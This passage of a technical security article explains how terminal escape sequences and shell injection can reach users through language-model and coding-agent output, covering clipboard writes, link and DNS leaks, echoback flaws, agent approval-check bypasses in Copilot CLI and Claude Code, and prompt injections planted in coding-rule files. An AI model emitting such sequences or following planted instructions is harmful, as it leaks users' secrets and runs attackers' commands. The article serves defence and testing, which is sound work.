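| iTerm2, image error (November 2026) | 3.6.1 to 3.7.8 | default | bash, Zsh or fish | none | nothing |

An attack with "none listed" may still depend on some condition. For example, the severity data in OSV's record of the first Kitty flaw indicate that the attack depends on a condition that isn't given in the description.

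None of these twelve attacks works as published on a fully updated terminal. Three of them date from the last six months, so a terminal counts as fully updated only if it runs this month's version.

### What a model would have to reproduce

The researchers demonstrated these flaws with text files, `printf` commands, archives, commit messages, process names and SSH sessions, but not with a language model's output. Embrace The Red's tests showed that a model can produce other kinds of working control sequences. An echoback attack through a model is therefore plausible, but those tests did not include one.

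How exact the model would have to be varies a great deal:

| Flaw | What the model must output | Effect of a small mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Title report | a title sequence and a query | a wrong letter in the title changes the command; a wrong byte in the query prevents the reply |
| Ghostty | two titles and two queries, in order | the shell may stay in the wrong mode |
| iTerm2, image error | one request with a base64 path | the path changes, and may lose its newlines |
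| iTerm2, SSH helper | an announcement and several answers, in order, with SSH arguments of an exact length | the last line no longer matches the file's name |

The SSH helper is the least tolerant of errors. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so one missing byte changes all the encoded text after it, including the name that has to match the file.

Still, the need for exact sequences offers little protection, because the model can copy them from the planted text. A model that copied each character correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 40-character sequence without a mistake 96% of the time and a 500-character one 61% of the time. An attacker who could try repeatedly would succeed with either. The program is more likely than the model to break the attack by accident, for example by wrapping long lines or printing a progress indicator in the middle of a sequence.

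None of this matters if an agent prints a tool's output or a file name directly, in which case the demonstrations with files are close to a direct test of the first three steps.

The fourth step is less certain, because a terminal reply goes to whichever program is reading the input. A simple tool like `dillma.py` prints the model's answer and exits, so the shell reads the reply, just as it does after `cat`. A coding agent is usually still running and reads the reply itself. It may recognise and discard the reply. If it doesn't, the attacker's text could appear in the user's input box, and a newline could submit it as the user's next message or answer an open approval prompt. With a full echoback flaw, the attacker could also try sending Ctrl-C first to close the agent, as Leadbeater did with `top`.

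A tester can check this safely by using `notes` as the title. The tester turns on title reporting in a terminal that offers the setting, has a stub tool return the two sequences from the start of this section, and watches the agent's input box. If `notes` appears there, the agent treats terminal replies as typing. The tester should turn title reporting off after the test.

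## Clipboard writes, links and stored values that act later

An echoback attack begins as soon as the output appears. Output can also leave clipboard text, a link or a stored value that does no harm until the user pastes, clicks or opens a new tab. By then the output may have scrolled out of sight, so the user has little reason to connect it with the harm.

| What the output plants | What sets it off | What the user would notice | Result |
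|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the clipboard | pasting it into a shell | a command they did not copy | a command |
| A link with data in its address | clicking it | the address, if the terminal or browser shows it | a leak |
| A host name in a working directory (Apple's Terminal) | nothing further | nothing | a leak |
| A working directory containing a quotation mark (Windows Terminal) | duplicating the tab | a new tab in the wrong directory | a command |
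| A background setting (rxvt-unicode) | a second sequence in the same output | probably nothing | a command |

### Writing to the clipboard

OSC 52 lets a program put text on the clipboard. It is useful over SSH, where a text editor on the server has no other easy way to reach the clipboard on the user's own computer. The sequence contains a letter that selects the clipboard, followed by the text in base64:

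`printf '\033]52;c;b25lCnR3bwo=\007'`

The last part decodes to "one", a newline, "two" and another newline. A terminal that accepts the sequence replaces the user's clipboard contents with this text and displays nothing. Leadbeater's full write-up on dgl.cx adds that this usually works even while the terminal is in the background. Base64 also hides the text from anyone who reads the raw output.

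The terminal passes pasted text to the shell as if the user had typed it, so a command that ends with a newline runs before the user can read it.

In Embrace The Red's clipboard tests, most terminals removed the final newline, but a video shows the pasted text running in one that kept it. The post doesn't include the names or number of terminals tested, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular terminal is safe.

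Removing only the final newline is a partial defence anyway. If the text has two lines, the newline between them still runs the first.

### What bracketed paste changes

Bracketed paste lets a program distinguish pasted text from typed text. The shell turns it on by printing `ESC[?2004h`. The terminal then puts `ESC[200~` before any pasted text and `ESC[201~` after it. The shell inserts everything between these markers into the command line without acting on the newlines, so the user sees the whole text and has to press Enter to run it. Current versions of bash, Zsh and fish turn on bracketed paste by default.

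The clipboard example above also works as a test. After running it, the tester pastes at the shell prompt:

| What happens | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The shell can't find a command called `one`, or one called `two` | both newlines acted as Enter |
| The shell can't find `one`, and `two` waits at the prompt | the terminal removed only the final newline |
| Both lines wait at the prompt | bracketed paste is working |
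| The terminal shows a warning | the terminal checks pasted text itself |
| Something else appears | the terminal did not accept the clipboard write |

Bracketed paste depends on the terminal to remove the closing marker from pasted text. Otherwise an attacker could include the marker, and the shell would treat the text after it as typed input. Apple's Terminal had a flaw in this feature until macOS 10.13.4. Rapid7 (2018) lists the flaw as allowing command injection through pasted content, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, but does not explain how the attack works.

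Output can also turn bracketed paste off, because the terminal acts on the escape sequence `ESC[?2004l` no matter which program printed it. A shell normally turns the feature on again at the next prompt. A coding agent has its own input box and may turn bracketed paste on only once, at startup. If the attacker's output turned it off during the session, a pasted newline could submit the text to the model as the user's message.

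Since macOS 26.4, Apple's Terminal has also warned users when they paste text from a web browser, messaging app or similar program. Apple states that the warning appears regardless of the text, and a researcher cited by acodega in *macOS Tahoe 26.4* also found that the feature does not scan for malicious commands. Text that a terminal's own output placed on the clipboard comes from neither a browser nor a messaging app, so the warning may not appear. According to Gadget Hacks, early reports suggested that the feature doesn't cover other terminals such as iTerm2, Alacritty and Warp.

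The attack still works only if the user pastes before copying anything else. An attacker can make this more likely by having the model output a notice that it has copied a command for the user, which some tools really do.

### Reading the clipboard

An OSC 52 sequence with a question mark in place of the base64 text reads the clipboard, and the terminal sends the contents back as a reply. xterm allows this by default, but Debian, Red Hat and OpenBSD disable it. Few other terminals support clipboard reads.

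Leadbeater wrote a script that uses this feature over SSH. An attacker with full control of a server could run it to watch the clipboard of anyone logged in from a suitable terminal. The script pauses the user's shell on the server, sends the query and reads the reply itself.

Model output alone can't complete this attack, because the terminal's reply goes to the user's own shell or agent, not to the attacker. But an agent that treats the reply as typed input could include the clipboard's contents in the user's next message to the model, encoded in base64, which many models can decode.

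### Links that carry data

An attacker can plant an instruction for the model to end a link's address with something from its context, such as a password in a file it has read. If the password is `blue-folder`, the address might be `https://site.example/?t=blue-folder`. If the user clicks the link, the browser requests the whole address, and the site's owner can read the password in the server's log. The link's label need not match its address, as Trail of Bits pointed out, so the user may see only the words "full report".

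Web chat programs had the same problem with links and images in formatted answers. Embrace The Red reproduced it in VS Code's terminal. The test could not work in Apple's Terminal, which did not support clickable links of this kind.

VS Code's confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop the leak, but the user has to recognise that the address contains private data. Encoded text looks much like the tracking codes in ordinary web addresses. VS Code also stops asking about links to a domain once the user marks that domain as trusted.

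A long link address can hide data even from a user who checks the tooltip. Microsoft's release notes, reposted as *Windows Terminal Preview 1.16.3464.0 released to Windows 11*, describe a 2 MB limit on a link's address and a tooltip limited to the address's first 1,024 bytes. Microsoft added both limits because very long addresses could crash the program. An attacker could fill the visible part with harmless text and put the data after it, if the browser and server accept an address that long.

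Removing control characters does not fully prevent the leak, because many terminals also make plain-text web addresses clickable, but the user can then see the address before clicking.

### A directory name that broke out of a link

A program that creates links can also let control characters into the terminal by accident. Claude HUD is an add-on for Claude Code that displays the current directory and Git branch as links. Versions up to 0.0.12 copied the directory name into the link sequence unchanged. *CVE-2026-47090* (2026), a write-up of the flaw, tested it with a directory name similar to this one, shown in caret notation:

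`/tmp/poc^[\^[[31mred`

An escape character followed by a backslash ends a link's address. The terminal therefore treated the rest of the name as ordinary output and applied the colour sequence. An attacker could put other sequences in the same place, including an OSC 52 clipboard write. An archive could contain a folder with such a name. The sequences would then take effect, without the model's involvement, each time the display refreshed while the user worked in that folder.

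The evidence for the branch link is weaker. Git's rules for branch names prevent a name from ending the link early. Claude HUD builds the link from the remote repository's address, which can point to an attacker's server, and clicking the branch name then sends a request there. The request in the write-up contains an API key, but only because the tester had put the key in the repository's address. An attacker who chose the address would already know what it contained, so the click would reveal little more than the branch name and the user's internet address.

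This helps explain why VulnCheck's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks*, which credits Katriel Moses with the discovery, gives the flaw a low score of 2.4 out of 10. *CVE-2026-47090* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists a medium score of 4.6 from an older version of the scoring system.

Claude HUD's developer merged a fix on 22 April 2026, three days after the vulnerability report. The program now removes control characters from the values it displays, accepts only `https` and `file` addresses in links, and encodes the branch name before adding it to a link's address. The advisory identifies the fix by its commit, 234d9aa, and gives no fixed version number, so users of 0.0.12 should check that their copy includes it.

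### Lookups that need no click

A shell can use OSC 7 to send the terminal its current directory as a `file://` address, so that a new tab opens in the same place. The address can include a computer's name because the shell may be running on another machine.

When Apple's Terminal received such an address, it looked the name up in DNS, the internet's directory of host names. Leadbeater concluded that it was checking whether the name belonged to the user's own Mac. The lookup can carry data. If the output gives the name as `blue-folder.attacker.example`, the request eventually reaches the name server for `attacker.example`, whose owner can read `blue-folder` even if the lookup finds nothing.

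A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, so one lookup could carry roughly a hundred bytes in hexadecimal. That is enough for most passwords, and one model response can contain many lookups.

An OSC7 sequence can trigger a lookup without giving the user a chance to refuse. In August 2023, singe confirmed in *Using OSC7 to trigger a canary token in text files* that the sequence leaves no mark on the screen. It caused a lookup in Apple's Terminal but not in Windows Terminal, Microsoft's command shell or Alacritty.

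Embrace The Red found in December 2024 that the method still worked and could leak anything in the prompt's context. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini produced the sequence by running code. A code tool can also convert the stolen text to hexadecimal, which a model might get wrong on its own. MITRE's *CWE-150* has used this lookup since April 2026 as its example of how model output can leak information through a terminal.

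The leak can also bypass a network boundary. A server may have no internet access, but if an administrator displays its logs on an internet-connected Mac, the Mac makes the lookup.

iTerm2 had an earlier problem of this type that needed no escape sequence. According to GCVE (2017), version 3.0.0 introduced a default feature that checked whether the text under the mouse pointer was a web address by sending it out as an unencrypted DNS query. Passwords on the screen could therefore leave the computer when the user merely moved the mouse over them. Version 3.1.1 fixed it.

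### Whether Apple's Terminal still makes the lookup

Apple has probably fixed the leak, but there is little public evidence. *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration*, published by the security vendor Security Arsenal on 17 July 2026, reports that Apple changed Terminal's behaviour in a 2026 macOS update. It gives no version number, and Apple's advisory gave no CVE number. The report is more credible because it links to a 2026 post about the fix on Embrace The Red, the blog of Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the leak.

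The article's advice on detecting attacks is much less reliable, and an administrator who finds nothing with its rules has little evidence that no attack occurred. Its file search looks for OSC 8 and OSC 5 sequences, but the lookup uses OSC 7. Its network rule looks for DNS traffic from the Terminal program, but macOS normally sends lookups through a separate system service. The rule also ignores requests to private network addresses, where many homes and offices have their DNS server.

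A direct test is better. The tester needs a domain whose DNS requests they can see, or a free "canary" service that reports lookups of a unique name. They replace the name below with their own:

`printf '\033]7;file://test1.example.com/\007'`

If a request for the name arrives, that Mac is still vulnerable. Each attempt needs a new name, because a DNS server may answer a repeated request from its cache. The tester should also look up another new name with `nslookup` to check that the monitoring works, because broken monitoring would make a vulnerable Mac look fixed.

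### A working directory that became a command

Windows Terminal had a more serious flaw in how it stored the working directory. It accepts the directory through OSC 9;9, a sequence from the ConEmu terminal, and starts a new shell in that directory when the user duplicates a tab.

For tabs running Linux through WSL, Microsoft's Linux system for Windows, it did this by putting the directory in quotation marks after `wsl --cd` and running the result. It did not check whether the directory contained a quotation mark, so one in the right place ended the path early and made the text after it part of the command (CVE-2022-44702).

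The user triggered it by pressing Ctrl+Shift+D or choosing the menu item. In Leadbeater's demonstration, the new tab opened the Windows calculator and then started an ordinary shell in the user's home directory. If the program had been less visible than the calculator, the only sign of a problem might have been that the shell started in the wrong directory.

Some users had set up their shell to report its directory at every prompt, which undid the attack by replacing the planted directory with the real one. A coding agent would have weakened that protection, because the shell prints no prompt while the agent is running, so the planted directory would have stayed in place until the agent closed. A user who duplicated the tab before then, perhaps to run a command alongside the agent, would have triggered the attack.

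Microsoft changed Windows Terminal to reject malformed paths before they reach `wsl --cd`. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-44702* (2022) rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.8 and lists versions before 1.15.2874 as affected. The release notes list the same fix as new in Preview 1.16.3464.0, so earlier 1.16 previews were probably vulnerable too, although a scanner that checked only for versions before 1.15.2874 would have passed them.

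### A background setting that ran as code

The terminal rxvt-unicode had a similar quoting mistake (CVE-2022-4170), but the attacker did not have to wait for the user to act. An extension let output change the window's background by inserting the requested settings into a small Perl program and running it.

The first of the attack's two sequences set the background's tint to a single backslash. In Perl, a backslash before a closing quotation mark makes the mark part of the text, so the quoted text continued into the next setting. The second sequence set that value to text that closed the quotation, followed by the attacker's code. Perl ran the code as soon as the terminal processed the second sequence.

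The extension had to be active, but users could have it running without knowing, because rxvt-unicode loaded it automatically if they had turned on certain display options, such as a transparent window.

Unlike echoback, both flaws make the terminal start the command itself, without sending any input to the shell, so bracketed paste and the shell's key bindings do not affect them. Leadbeater demonstrated both with `printf`, not a model.

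In 2022, Carter Sande found a related flaw in the Kitty terminal, CVE-2022-41322. Output could create a desktop notification that could run a command when clicked. A user might easily click it without connecting it to the terminal.

Leadbeater recommended a fix to the quoting in rxvt-unicode 9.25 and 9.26. Version 9.30 was already safe, but only because a wrong number in the code happened to stop the attack. Correcting that number without also fixing the quoting would have brought the flaw back.

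## When a program passes model output to a shell

If a program puts model output into text that a shell executes as commands, an attacker's command can run even when the terminal is fully patched. The attack needs only printable characters, such as the semicolon and the dollar sign, and can work even if the program has no window. OWASP lists this mistake first among its examples of improper output handling, and advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose input the program has to check.

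The mistake usually appears in small scripts that ask a model for a file name, a label or a summary and use the answer in a command. The security company Aikido describes automated GitHub workflows that put the text of an issue into a model's prompt and then use the answer in shell commands. Those commands may run with access to the whole repository or to cloud accounts. On a public project, an attacker may be able to exploit this just by opening an issue.

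### Which constructs run the text as commands

The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard for Unix shells, specifies that a shell first divides a line into words and operators, such as the semicolon that separates two commands. The shell then replaces variables and command substitutions with their values. It treats a semicolon inside a substituted value as an ordinary character because it has already finished looking for operators.

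These lines show the difference:

```sh
reply='one; echo two'
echo $reply
eval "echo $reply"
```

The second line prints `one; echo two`. The third prints `one` and `two` on separate lines. According to The Open Group's *eval*, `eval` joins its arguments into a command, which the shell then reads and executes. The semicolon is already in the text when the shell reads it this second time, so it separates two commands.

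In this table, `ask-model` stands for any program that prints a model's answer:

| Construct | Example | What the shell does with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe to a shell | `ask-model \| sh` | reads all of it as commands |
| `eval` | `eval "cat $reply"` | reads it as part of a command line |
| System call built from a string | `system("cat " + reply)` | reads it as part of a command line |
| Unquoted substitution | `cat $(ask-model)` | splits it into words and expands wildcards |
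| Quoted substitution | `cat "$(ask-model)"` | passes it on as one argument |

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises against using model output in any of the first three ways.

Unquoted substitution is less dangerous but can still do damage. As GNU's *Word Splitting* explains, bash normally splits the result at spaces, tabs and newlines, so the answer `draft notes.txt` becomes two file names. A lone asterisk becomes the names of all visible files in the folder, so a command that deletes or uploads files could act on all of them. Zsh by default splits the result of `$(...)` but not the value of a variable, so a script that works in Zsh may misbehave in bash.

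Unquoted substitution can also let the model's output determine which command runs, if the developer has not written a command name. If a line consists only of `$(ask-model)`, the shell uses the first word of the answer as the command name, so the answer `echo hello` would run `echo`.

Quotation marks protect text only from the shell that first processes it, and some commands pass the text to a second shell. In `ssh server cat "$reply"`, the local shell passes the model's answer to `ssh` as one argument. `ssh` then joins its arguments with spaces and sends the result to a shell on the server, which parses it as a new command line.

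Workflow files have a similar problem. GitHub explains that its automation service replaces expressions inside `${{ }}` with their values before the shell script starts, so the shell cannot distinguish a value from the developer's own code. In GitHub's example, the script puts a pull request's title between double quotation marks. The title contains a quotation mark that ends the quoted text early, and the shell then runs a harmless command in the title that lists files. A developer can avoid this by storing the value in an environment variable and writing `"$TITLE"` in the script, because the shell then looks for operators before it inserts the title.

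### A file name that contains a semicolon

Suppose a tool asks a model which file to open, and the model answers `notes.txt; echo hello`. This Python program uses the answer in two ways:

```python
import subprocess
name = "notes.txt; echo hello"
subprocess.run("cat " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["cat", name])
```

| | Pasted into a command string | Passed as a separate argument |
|---|---|---|
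| Program that Python starts | `sh` | `cat` |
| What that program receives | the command line `cat notes.txt; echo hello` | one argument, `notes.txt; echo hello` |
| What runs | `cat notes.txt`, then `echo hello` | `cat` |
| What the user sees | the file, or an error, and then `hello` | an error, because no file has that name |

The second call doesn't use a shell, so the semicolon has no special meaning. Unix allows a file to be named `notes.txt; echo hello`, and if one existed, `cat` would open it.

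Adding quotation marks by hand is unreliable. The shell still runs command substitutions inside double quotation marks, and a single quotation mark in the model's output ends single-quoted text. Python's `shlex.quote` handles both problems for Unix shells, so it suits programs that need a shell feature such as a pipe. Programs that don't need one can run the command directly, without a shell.

OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* describes an MCP server that put input from the model's tool call into a command string and ran the string with `exec`, a Node.js function that uses a shell. A prompt injection could make the model supply input containing shell operators. The advisory recommends `execFile`, which runs a fixed program and takes its arguments separately.

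Passing arguments separately gives a weaker guarantee on Windows, because a new program receives a single command line and splits it into arguments by its own rules. Batch files also run through the Windows command prompt, which again gives some characters a special meaning.

### A file name that begins with a dash

A program that receives a separate argument still has to decide whether it is a file name or an option, and most Unix programs go by the first character. If the model's answer is `--version`, this call does not look for a file of that name:

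`subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--version"])`

If the "file name" is `--version`, `wc` on most Linux systems prints its version number instead of counting lines. `sort` has an option that names a file to write to, so a badly chosen "file name" could overwrite the user's work. Some programs have options that start another program, and with these an attacker who can choose only one argument may still be able to run a command.

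Shell quoting makes no difference here, because the shell removes the quotation marks before it starts the program. The Open Group exempts the hyphen from its advice to quote special characters, since file names often contain it. A filter that rejects only shell operators would accept the name.

Many programs treat everything after a bare `--` as a file name, so `["wc", "-l", "--", name]` fixes the example. For a file in the current folder, putting `./` before the name is more reliable, because it also works with programs that don't recognise `--` and with a file called `-`, which many programs would otherwise treat as standard input.

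An argument that begins with a dash can come from a filename as well as from the model. If a script contains an unquoted `*` and a downloaded project includes a file whose name begins with a dash, the shell passes that name to the command, which may read it as an option. Writing `./*` instead avoids the problem.

### How models and people write this code

Developers now often ask a model to write the code that runs such commands, so the code models tend to write affects how common the flaw is. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared 117 code samples from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow with 411 from nine open-weight models, covering 31 security-related programming tasks. Rashidi gave the models ordinary requests that did not ask for secure code, then used text patterns to search every sample for safe and unsafe coding practices.

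One task was to run a shell command with an argument from the user, in Python:

| Pattern found | Models (12 samples) | Stack Overflow (7 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| `shell=True` | 5 (42%) | 1 (14%) |
| Arguments passed as a list | 2 (17%) | 1 (14%) |
| Check on the input | 3 (25%) | 0 |

The models used the unsafe form three times as often as the people on Stack Overflow, but the samples are too small to support a general claim. If both groups were equally likely to use it, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction nearly one time in four. The comparison is also uneven, because the people on Stack Overflow were answering other people's questions, not the prompt the models received.

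The patterns may have missed some safe code too. At least five of the twelve model samples matched neither of the first two rows. One answer that Rashidi prints, from a Mistral model, stores its arguments in a list and passes the list to `subprocess.run` on a later line, which a simple text search can miss. That answer doesn't pass the file name through a shell, but it puts no `--` before the name, so the command would still treat a name beginning with a dash as an option.

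Across all the tasks, the models scored better on security than the Stack Overflow answers. Rashidi suggests that models do well when the safe choice is a well-known library and badly when the developer has to think of a threat that isn't mentioned in the request. In a second experiment, which fits this explanation, Rashidi gave models a program containing `shell=True` and asked them to fix the security problem. They succeeded in six of seven attempts. The models could evidently produce the safe form, so naming the threat in the request is an easy precaution, though it does not replace searching the finished code for `shell=True`, `eval` and similar calls.

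### When an agent and the shell read a command differently

Coding agents run whole commands written by a model, so they can't treat the model's text as a single argument. Many instead check each command, run it immediately if it looks harmless, and otherwise ask the user. The agent's own code parses the command for this check, and a shell parses it again to run it. If they parse it differently, the shell runs a different command from the one the agent checked.

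GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) reports a flaw in the safety check of GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. The check could classify a command as "read-only" even though bash would run other commands hidden inside it during expansion. An attacker could exploit the flaw through text in a repository or a response from an MCP server. All versions before 0.0.423 were vulnerable.

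OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) describes a similar error in Claude Code, CVE-2025-54795, in which a command parsing mistake let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. To exploit it, an attacker had to get text into the model's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.20 and had forced users off all versions before 1.0.24 by the time the advisory appeared in August 2025.

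Both advisories rate the severity close to 9 out of 10. In both attacks, the agent wrongly decides that the command needs no approval, so the attacker doesn't need a prompt that displays the wrong text. The Gemini CLI flaw that Tracebit reported had the same basic cause, because the agent used the `grep` at the start of a line to decide whether the whole line needed approval.

Such mismatches are hard to eliminate because the shell language is large and varies between shells. The Open Group leaves the meaning of some constructs unspecified, and bash adds features of its own, so a checker that parses standard shell correctly can still misinterpret a bash command. Aliases can also replace a command's name after the agent has approved it.

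An agent can avoid a second reading by the shell if it splits the command into a program name and arguments, checks those, and starts the program with them directly. It then loses pipes, loops and other shell features. An agent that keeps the shell should ask the user about any command that its checker cannot fully interpret. The user will sometimes be asked about harmless commands, but this reduces the risk that a harmful one runs without approval.

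### Commands that the agent had permission to run

An agent can also run an attacker's command even when every program interprets it correctly. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 instructions in files of coding rules, which developers often download and add to their projects. They gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks, with both editors set to run commands without user approval. The planted instructions succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the setup.

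The planted text described a task, such as listing all environment variables, and presented it as a necessary first step for debugging. The model wrote the command itself, the editor ran it as its settings allowed, and the shell executed it as written. Quoting, separate arguments or a better parser would not have prevented this. The experiment used Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age.

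A reviewer can tell the two problems apart by comparing the command the agent approved with what ran. A difference points to a fault in how the program handles shell text, which a developer can fix in code. If they match, the questions are why the model followed the planted text and whether the agent should have been allowed to run that command without asking first. A script that pipes a model's answer into `sh` is a case of the second problem, because its developer has in effect permitted every command the model might write.

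### Shell quoting and terminal filtering

Making text safe for a shell does not make it safe for a terminal. These lines quote the variable correctly, and the word still appears in magenta:

```sh
text=$(printf '\033[35mhello\033[0m')
printf '%s\n' "$text"
```

Quotation marks make the shell leave characters as they are, including the escape character (ESC). `shlex.quote` also leaves it unchanged. Bash's `printf '%q'` writes it as visible text, but a shell that reads the result turns it back into the real character.

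The reverse also holds. This table shows what happens to `^[[35mnotes.txt^[[0m; echo hello`, with real escape characters, if a program prints it and also puts it into a `cat` command string:

| Treatment | In the terminal | In the shell |
|---|---|---|
| None | magenta text | two commands |
| Shell quoting | magenta text | one argument |
| Removing escape sequences | plain text | two commands |
| Removing escape sequences, then shell quoting | plain text | one argument |

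A filter for terminal output has no reason to touch the semicolon, so the third row still runs `echo`.

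## Rating a finding and deciding who should fix it

An attack through terminal output works only if four conditions all hold:

1. The attacker can get text into something the program prints.
2. The control characters in that text reach the terminal.
3. The terminal or the reader responds in a way that does harm.
4. Any further trigger occurs, such as a key press, a paste or a click.

A reviewer should rate each kind of harm separately, because the same bytes may mislead the reader and yet get no useful reply from the terminal. Averaging the conditions would be a mistake, since one that fails stops that harm however bad the others look. What the attacker can still do depends on which one it is:

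| Condition removed | Example | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text | the program reads only files the user wrote | nothing |
| Control characters | the program prints them in caret notation | make false statements in plain text, or attack a program that passes the text to a shell |
| Harmful response | the user updates a terminal that had an echoback flaw | mislead the reader |
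| Trigger | the user never pastes the planted text | try again, or try someone else |

A missing trigger is the weakest protection of the four, because the attacker's text can ask the user to supply it.

### Three rated set-ups

| | Summarising script | Agent that asks for approval | Agent in an untrusted repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | updated | updated | has a known echoback flaw |
| Who supplies the text | a web page's owner | a tool's operator, or the owner of a page it fetches | the project's authors |
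| How control characters arrive | the model writes or copies them | the agent prints tool output raw | the agent prints file names and contents raw |
| Harmful response | the reader sees an altered summary | the reader sees an altered prompt | the terminal types the attacker's text |
| Trigger | a paste or a click, for some attacks | the user approves | none, for most recent flaws |
| Rating | low | high | critical until the user updates the terminal |

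The script rates low because control characters add little for an attacker who can already make the model write a false summary in ordinary text. The rating rises to medium if the model's prompt contains secrets that a link could leak, or if the user's shell runs pasted lines immediately.

The agent with approval prompts rates high even though its terminal has no flaw. The attacker has to get the model to request a harmful command and then disguise that command in the approval prompt. Earlier output can't overwrite a prompt drawn after it, so any cursor movements used for the disguise have to be in the request itself, such as in the command or the tool's title, or in output that arrives while the prompt is open. Earlier output can still hide the prompt's text by setting the text colour to match the background, unless the agent resets the colour.

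If this agent filtered everything it printed, the harmful request would still appear, but the user could read it, so a medium rating would be fair. If the user approves every request, the forged text makes no difference. In that case the rating stays high, and the remedy is to restrict what the agent may run.

In the untrusted repository case, nobody has to decide anything between the text being displayed and the command running. The iTerm2 flaw found by Calif needs a matching file, but the repository can supply it, so that condition shouldn't lower the rating here. It is uncertain whether the terminal's reply would reach the shell while an agent is running, but I would keep the rating anyway, because a developer who opens a repository in an agent will probably also run `cat` or `git log` there. Updating the terminal takes a few minutes and lowers the rating to high, the same as for the agent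 with approval prompts.

### Why published scores differ

Most vulnerability records carry a score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score is calculated from a vector, a short list of values describing how the attack works and what harm it does. The scores for all the flaws below use version 3.1. One of these flaws is in mmctl, the administrators' command-line tool for the chat server Mattermost. According to GCVE's *Terminal Escape Injection in mmctl Report Posts Command* (2026), mmctl printed users' posts without filtering them, so a post could forge a prompt on the administrator's screen or replace the clipboard's contents.

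| Flaw | Scored by | Attack route | Complexity | User action | Harm to confidentiality, integrity, availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, tool titles (CVE-2026-35651) | OSV's record | network | low | required | none, low, none | 4.3 |
| Claude HUD, links (CVE-2026-47090) | VulnCheck | local | low | required | low, low, none | 4.6 |
| iTerm2, SSH helper (CVE-2026-41253) | MITRE | local | high | none | high, high, low | 6.9 |
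| The same | NIST | local | low | required | high, high, high | 7.8 |
| Mattermost, mmctl (CVE-2026-3108) | Mattermost | network | high | required | high, high, high | 8.0 |
| The same | NIST | network | low | none | high, high, high | 8.8 |

The harm column explains most of the gap between OpenClaw and Mattermost. Both flaws let an attacker forge text that a person relies on. OpenClaw's vector counts only the forged text, whereas Mattermost's counts everything that could follow if the administrator were deceived. OpenClaw would score 8.8 with Mattermost's harm values, and Mattermost would score 3.0 with OpenClaw's. A team that fixed the higher-scoring flaw first would leave OpenClaw's approval prompt until later, although forging that prompt leads more directly to command execution.

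Which of two flaws ranks as more serious can also depend on the version of CVSS. VulnCheck gives Claude HUD 4.6 under version 3.1 and 2.4 under version 4.0, while OSV gives OpenClaw 4.3 and 5.3, so Claude HUD ranks above OpenClaw only under the older version. Version 4.0 records harm to the flawed program separately from harm to other systems. VulnCheck entered no harm to Claude HUD and a little to other systems, presumably the terminal, while OpenClaw's vector records the harm as affecting OpenClaw. Scores from different versions shouldn't appear in one ranking.

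Some of Claude HUD's values are also debatable. The vector requires the attacker to have an account and the user to take a deliberate action. Those requirements fit an attack that relies on a clicked link, but not one that uses a folder name from a downloaded archive, which needs no account or click.

MITRE and NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, scored the iTerm2 flaw differently (GCVE, 2026). NIST added its score on 18 May, a month after the flaw became public, according to CVEFeed's *iTerm2 SSH Conductor Protocol Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). They differ most on attack complexity, and changing only that value in MITRE's vector raises its score from 6.9 to 8.0. MITRE's "high" fits an attack through a server's welcome message, which can't deliver the matching file, while NIST's "low" fits an archive that contains both the text file and the matching file. NIST is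 also right that a user has to display the text.

Mattermost's own vector for the flaw is more accurate than NIST's. NIST rated the flaw as needing no user action, but an administrator has to run mmctl. Correcting that value lowers NIST's score to 8.0, the same as Mattermost's.

### What a single score misses

kubectl is the command-line tool for Kubernetes, which runs software in isolated containers on groups of servers. It printed text from those containers without filtering it (CVE-2021-25743). INCIBE's *CVE-2021-25743* (2022) lists a score of 3.0. Its vector, in GCVE's *kubectl ANSI escape characters not filtered*, matches Mattermost's own vector for mmctl in everything except the harm. Two administrators' tools with the same fault are thus five points apart.

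The low score is reasonable for kubectl alone, but Leadbeater combined the flaw with others. A program in a container can write to a file called `/dev/termination-log`, and `kubectl describe` displays what it wrote. Ecosyste.ms' *Kubectl escape character handling PoC* (2023), a copy of the demonstration notes, describes how an attacker could get an administrator to view this output. The attacker writes control characters to the file and crashes the container, for example by using up its memory. When the administrator investigates with `kubectl describe`, the characters exploit a flaw in the terminal to run a command on the administrator's own computer. The attacker doesn't need access to the Kubernetes control interface, which administrators often block containers from using as a precaution.

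One of the terminal flaws in the demonstration, the Windows Terminal working-directory bug, scored 7.8. Neither that score nor kubectl's 3.0 covers an attacker escaping from a container to the administrator's computer. Keeping kubectl's vector but counting the full harm gives a score of 8.0.

Git for Windows was vulnerable to the `git log` attack because it came with both flawed programs, `less` and mintty, even though Git's own code was not at fault. G-Research adds that Visual Studio could install Git for Windows but did not update it with the rest of Visual Studio. A reviewer should therefore score the combination of programs users have installed, then check who delivers updates for each one.

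### The printing program, the terminal and the model

kubectl's flaw became public on 2 May 2021, according to Kubernetes' *ANSI escape characters in kubectl output are not being filtered*. Eviatar Gerzi, who discovered it, had first noticed that text in a related product could change his terminal's colours. He was not sure at the time whether this was serious, as Gerzi (2022), in *Don’t Trust This Title*, recalls. Kubernetes did not treat the flaw as serious either, and dgl.cx reports that Leadbeater fixed it himself after finding several flaws in terminals. His patch is dated 31 October 2022, almost 18 months after the disclosure.

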